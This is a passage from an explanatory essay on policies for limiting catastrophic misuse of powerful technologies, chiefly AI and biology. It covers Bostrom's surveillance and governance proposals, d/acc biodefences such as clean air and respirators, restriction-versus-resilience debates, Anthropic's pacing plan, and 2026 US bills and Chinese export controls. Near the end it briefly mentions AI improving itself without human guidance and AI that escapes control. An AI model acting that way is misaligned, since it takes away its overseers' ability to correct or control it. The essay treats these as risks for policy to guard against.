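Barriers of different kinds protect better than several versions of the same one. Three AI classifiers that learned from similar examples will probably miss similar requests. DNA screening depends on other companies, different software and a physical delivery, so if suppliers do it, it should fail for different reasons. Testers could measure how much the failures overlap by having the same trained team try to get past every barrier in turn. The tests by Esvelt, Microsoft, OpenAI and SecureBio each examined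 one kind of barrier, so multiplying their results would give a figure that nobody has checked.

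## Proposals for staying below the threshold

Proposals for limiting the risk from widely available destructive tools are meant to reduce at least one of four things: how powerful the tools are, how many people have them, how many are willing to misuse them, and how much harm each attempt does.

Bostrom considers four approaches: halting research, changing people's motives, policing individuals before they act, and governing the world much more effectively. He doubts that halting research or changing motives would achieve much, and argues that civilisation could cope with most vulnerabilities only by combining preventive policing with stronger global governance.

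### Halting or reordering research

A complete halt to research would stop tools from becoming more powerful, but Bostrom thinks it is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He counts ideas and institutions as technology, so people everywhere would have to stop inventing almost anything, including cures and defences.

He is more favourable to narrow limits, such as discouraging research on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could use less energy and fit into a smaller plant. That would make it easier to produce material for a bomb in secret, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for the danger. Society would lose little by discouraging this research, but far more if the limits extended to general AI or molecular biology, where the same work produces both useful and dangerous results.

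Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive before the weapons they counter. Bostrom suggests that scientists refuse to work on biological weapons, be cautious about speeding up DNA synthesis machines, and put more effort into monitoring outbreaks. But he accepts that changing the order of research can't solve the problem if destruction stays easier than protection for a long time.

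It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. A respirator protects its wearer and is useless as a weapon, but an AI model that finds software flaws helps either attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first.

### Changing motives

Bostrom doubts that society can prevent devastation by changing people's motives, mainly because one willing person may be enough to cause it. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, reducing the number of willing attackers from 1,000 to ten would not prevent the disaster.

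He makes an exception for the first years of a new technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories might be able to use it. Employers could then screen job applicants, which would give time for other measures. Screening would miss some people, as it missed the Germanwings pilot.

This pessimism applies most strongly to the most extreme weapons. If each attacker could kill thousands of people instead of billions, halving the number of attackers would halve the deaths. Programmes that keep people out of violent movements are therefore worth having, but society can't rely on them against a weapon that would let one person kill billions.

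### The high-tech panopticon

Preventive policing tries to stop attempts before they do harm. As an example of an intensive version, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions, and AI analyses what they record. If the AI detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may remove the tag only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. AI and human overseers monitor the officers for abuse.

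Bostrom supposes that the price of the technology for monitoring everyone might fall to about $140 per person a year, and calculates that it would then cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's population of about 8.2 billion, that is $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks savings from lower crime might cover the cost.

The system would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If AI wrongly flagged each person only once every ten years, officers would have to check more than two million false alarms a day. If one person in a million were a determined attacker, there would be about 8,200 of them, and a system that stopped 99 per cent would miss 82. Civilisation might survive 82 small nuclear bombs, but not 82 releases of a pathogen that could kill billions. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter,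 which would mean jailing 820,000 innocent people if there were 8,200 plotters.

The most serious objection is that the panopticon could make tyranny permanent. A government that could watch every meeting could break up any opposition before it grew. Bostrom acknowledges that the panopticon could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life.

He replies that a state could build the system in advance but leave most of it switched off. Designers could require several independent parties to agree before anyone used it, and show each official only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by removing the need for a hasty, less well-meant one in a crisis. Even if the risk rose overall, he thinks it might be worth accepting to prevent devastation. He claims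 only that the case for surveillance grows with the probability that the world is vulnerable, not that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

The reply is weakest on what happens after the people who carefully built the system leave office, because their successors would inherit it. A rule that several parties must agree is only as strong as the courts and police who enforce it. Nobody knows how likely a vulnerable world is, so it is also hard to say how much risk of tyranny would be worth accepting.

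#### Global governance

Policing within countries would not be enough if one country refused to take part. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom writes, a state that rejected surveillance to protect its citizens' privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates. A global authority could make every state comply, and he notes that a single dominant superpower could in theory do the same.

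He would like to strengthen global governance before a specific danger appears, because agreements can take decades. Nuclear disarmament could have removed a danger every side recognised and saved more than $10 trillion, yet the nuclear powers managed only limited cuts. They therefore seem unlikely to accept much stronger global governance to deal with a danger that is still hypothetical.

#### Surveillance that protects liberty

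Nielsen asks whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He calls such surveillance "provably beneficial". By "provable" he means very strong safeguards, backed by mathematical proof where possible.

He finds it somewhat encouraging that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet in his view has done surprisingly little harm. Most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight or competition and rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives, so designers have obvious improvements to try.

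Nielsen has not proposed a design. Apple is an imperfect model because its customers can leave and it can't arrest them, whereas a system for stopping mass murder could not let people opt out and would need the power to make arrests. Even if cryptography can guarantee what the system reveals to an official, it can't control what the official then does.

### Building the defences first

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. It resembles differential technological development but puts more weight on speeding up defences than on slowing down weapons. Buterin also prefers defences that people can use without a central authority. He argues that freedom is more likely to last where defence is easy, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

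Biology offers several concrete defences that work without anyone having to identify the attacker:

- **Clean indoor air.** Ventilation and filters remove airborne germs, and ultraviolet lamps can kill them. Far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, reduced airborne bacteria by more than 90 per cent in a room-sized test chamber in 2022.
- **Protective equipment.** A reusable respirator with replaceable filters can last for years in storage, so governments could stockpile enough for the workers who keep food, water and electricity running.
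- **Early detection.** Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in sewage and look for anything that is spreading fast, including pathogens nobody has seen before.

Partial defences can together stop an outbreak that none of them would stop alone. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. One case would then lead to about 59,000 new infections in the tenth round of transmission. If clean air halved the number each person infects, to 1.5, the tenth round would have about 58 new infections. If respirators halved it again, to 0.75, the outbreak would die out.

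Early detection is valuable for the same reason. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 30 days earlier is about a thousandth of the size.

These defences raise the access threshold, because fewer attempts would end in devastation. An attacker could try to get round them, perhaps with a disease that spreads by insects or one that takes months to cause symptoms. Stockpiled equipment also protects people only once it has been distributed. But cleaner air would also prevent colds and flu, so employers and schools would have a reason to pay for it even if there were never an attack.

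Few defences pay for themselves like this. Nielsen observes that Buterin wants the market to favour protective technology, but that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out how to make it do so.

### Using the months before a capability spreads

Dangerous AI capabilities usually appear first in a few expensive models and reach everyone later. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should expect the capabilities to spread and should use the buffer to prepare.

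She argues against permanent restriction because it gets harder every year. As methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. If the amount fell by two thirds each year, for example, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.2 million four years later. A government that could once have watched a few large data centres would then have to watch thousands of smaller ones, and eventually ordinary computers.

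How long a buffer needs to be depends on the defence. The recent lag of about four to ten months between closed and open-weight models is long enough to write and distribute many software fixes, and might be long enough to stockpile respirators. Putting air-cleaning equipment in most public buildings would take years, and the first Covid vaccine took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. CEPI, an international funder of vaccine research, hopes to cut this to 100 days, but even that would have been too slow to stop omicron from spreading widely.

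Toner's approach therefore suits computer security better than biology. For biological threats, governments would have to start on the slow defences before a dangerous model appeared, or lengthen the buffer by delaying its release.

### Restriction or resilience

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, much as they have tried to with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips to stop smuggling, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards on models that could help with mass-casualty attacks. All three measures would limit how many people have these capabilities.

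*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm. They think governments would struggle to enforce nonproliferation, and warn that the policy would leave the world relying on a few models, so that one flaw could affect everyone at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can reliably recognise misuse. A scammer may ask it only for a persuasive business email. An email provider can see that somebody has sent the message, with a suspicious link, to 50,000 strangers, so it is better placed to stop the scam. They therefore argue that society should strengthen defences where the harm would occur.

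Each side has the better argument for a different kind of danger. Society can recover from a scam or a hacked company and learn from it, so resilience works well against these dangers, especially as the tools have already spread. Learning from failure is much less acceptable if the first failure could kill a billion people. Some requests for help with a weapon are also easier to recognise than a request for help with a scam email.

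The analogy with nuclear weapons is imperfect because an attacker needs fissile material for every bomb, whereas advanced chips are most important for training a model. Chip controls are therefore much less effective once a developer has published the model's weights. This makes nonproliferation most useful before a capability spreads, which is also when the world most needs time to build defences.

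#### A tax on danger

Governments could also discourage wide access without banning it. Nielsen suggests an AI danger tax, similar to a carbon tax, which would make companies pay for the harm they cause to others, including harm from the open models they release. However, he expects anonymous groups with hardly any money to publish models too, and a tax would have little effect on them.

A tax equal to the expected harm would make the company in the earlier example restrict its dangerous product, at a cost of $50 million a year. But the tax could also cause too much restriction. If the expected harm were only $100 million and restriction would deprive customers of $500 million in benefits, the company would still restrict the product to avoid the tax, and society would lose $550 million to prevent $100 million of harm. Nielsen recognises that a tax would have to allow for such benefits, and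 that future harms are much harder to price than present ones.

### Who controls the restricted tools

People who want wide access to a powerful tool are also trying to prevent a catastrophe, because restricting the tool gives power to whoever still has it. In the twentieth century, governments killed tens of millions of their own people, far more than terrorists did. A state or company that alone controlled very capable AI might not need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, whose refusal has sometimes limited what rulers could do.

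Wide access to a technology protects people from tyranny only if they can use it to defend themselves. Citizens with good AI models might expose corruption, organise or protect their computers. Giving every citizen a pathogen would not usefully restrain a dictator, and it would let any one citizen kill the rest.

How much power a restriction gives to whoever imposes it depends on what it covers. A DNA supplier that refuses orders for dangerous viruses gains very little control over its customers, while a company that keeps the best general AI model to itself gains an advantage in almost everything. Narrow restrictions on the most dangerous capabilities therefore avoid much of the dilemma, if developers can separate those capabilities from the rest of the model.

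Who sets the rules also matters. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's later plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

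The suspicion has some basis. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. This is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't make slowing down a bad idea.

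In a January 2025 follow-up to his essay, Buterin described a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running, and the approval would apply to every chip or to none, so no government could exempt its own military. Buterin would use this only if weaker measures such as legal liability seemed inadequate. Getting rival governments to install the controls would be very difficult, but the idea shows that a restriction doesn't have to leave one group in sole possession of the technology.

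Nielsen is "extremely uneasy" that defensive technology also shifts power towards the people who can design and build it. Resilience may concentrate less power than restriction, but it still makes everyone else more dependent on engineers.

### Policies on the table in late 2026

Amodei's November 2026 plan would mainly slow the growth of AI's power. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

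Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it would be infeasible, would delay AI's benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on stronger ones. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in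 *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This limits how many people have the newest tools, though customers can still use rival companies' models or open ones. The pause illustrates the dilemma about power, because Anthropic can keep using models that the public can't.

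#### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American bills, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Blocking a release could limit how many people get a capability, which matters most for open-weight models.

The **FRONTIER Act** is the least demanding of these proposals. The original July version aimed for uniform national standards so that companies would not face different rules in each state (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The November revision lets states go further and adds self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). The revision contains no binding federal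 safety standards.

The **MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

The **SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. That would reduce the power a company gains by keeping a model to itself. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. The bill would impose civil penalties and allow emergency orders against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against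 other people, a provision aimed more at AI that escapes control than at misuse.

#### China's draft export controls

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that preventing misuse was one of the stated aims. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, so they could reduce the number of people abroad who hold those models. But they would not cover foreigners' use of a model through a website or app, and would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Unless the final rules are stricter, the controls will do little to slow the spread of Chinese open-weight models.

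| Policy | Quantity it would mainly change | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed waits and limits on training | Power of the tools | Needs a law, and foreign developers may not follow it |
| Anthropic's pause on general release | Number of holders | Rival and open models remain available |
| FRONTIER Act | Number of holders, if the regulator blocks a model | No binding federal safety standards |
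| MONITOR Act | Number of holders | Developers abroad could still publish open models |
| SAFE AI Act | Power of the tools and number of holders | Most measures would start after 18 months |
| China's draft export controls | Number of holders abroad | Exempts published open-source technology |

None of these policies would greatly change the number of people willing to attack. They also leave most physical defences, such as clean air and stockpiles of respirators, to other laws and budgets.

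The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act is long compared with how quickly capabilities spread. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability on the day the bill passed, and an open model matched it six months later, the ability would have been publicly available for a year before most of the rules took effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but an order against an American company would not stop a developer in another country from publishing the open model's weights.
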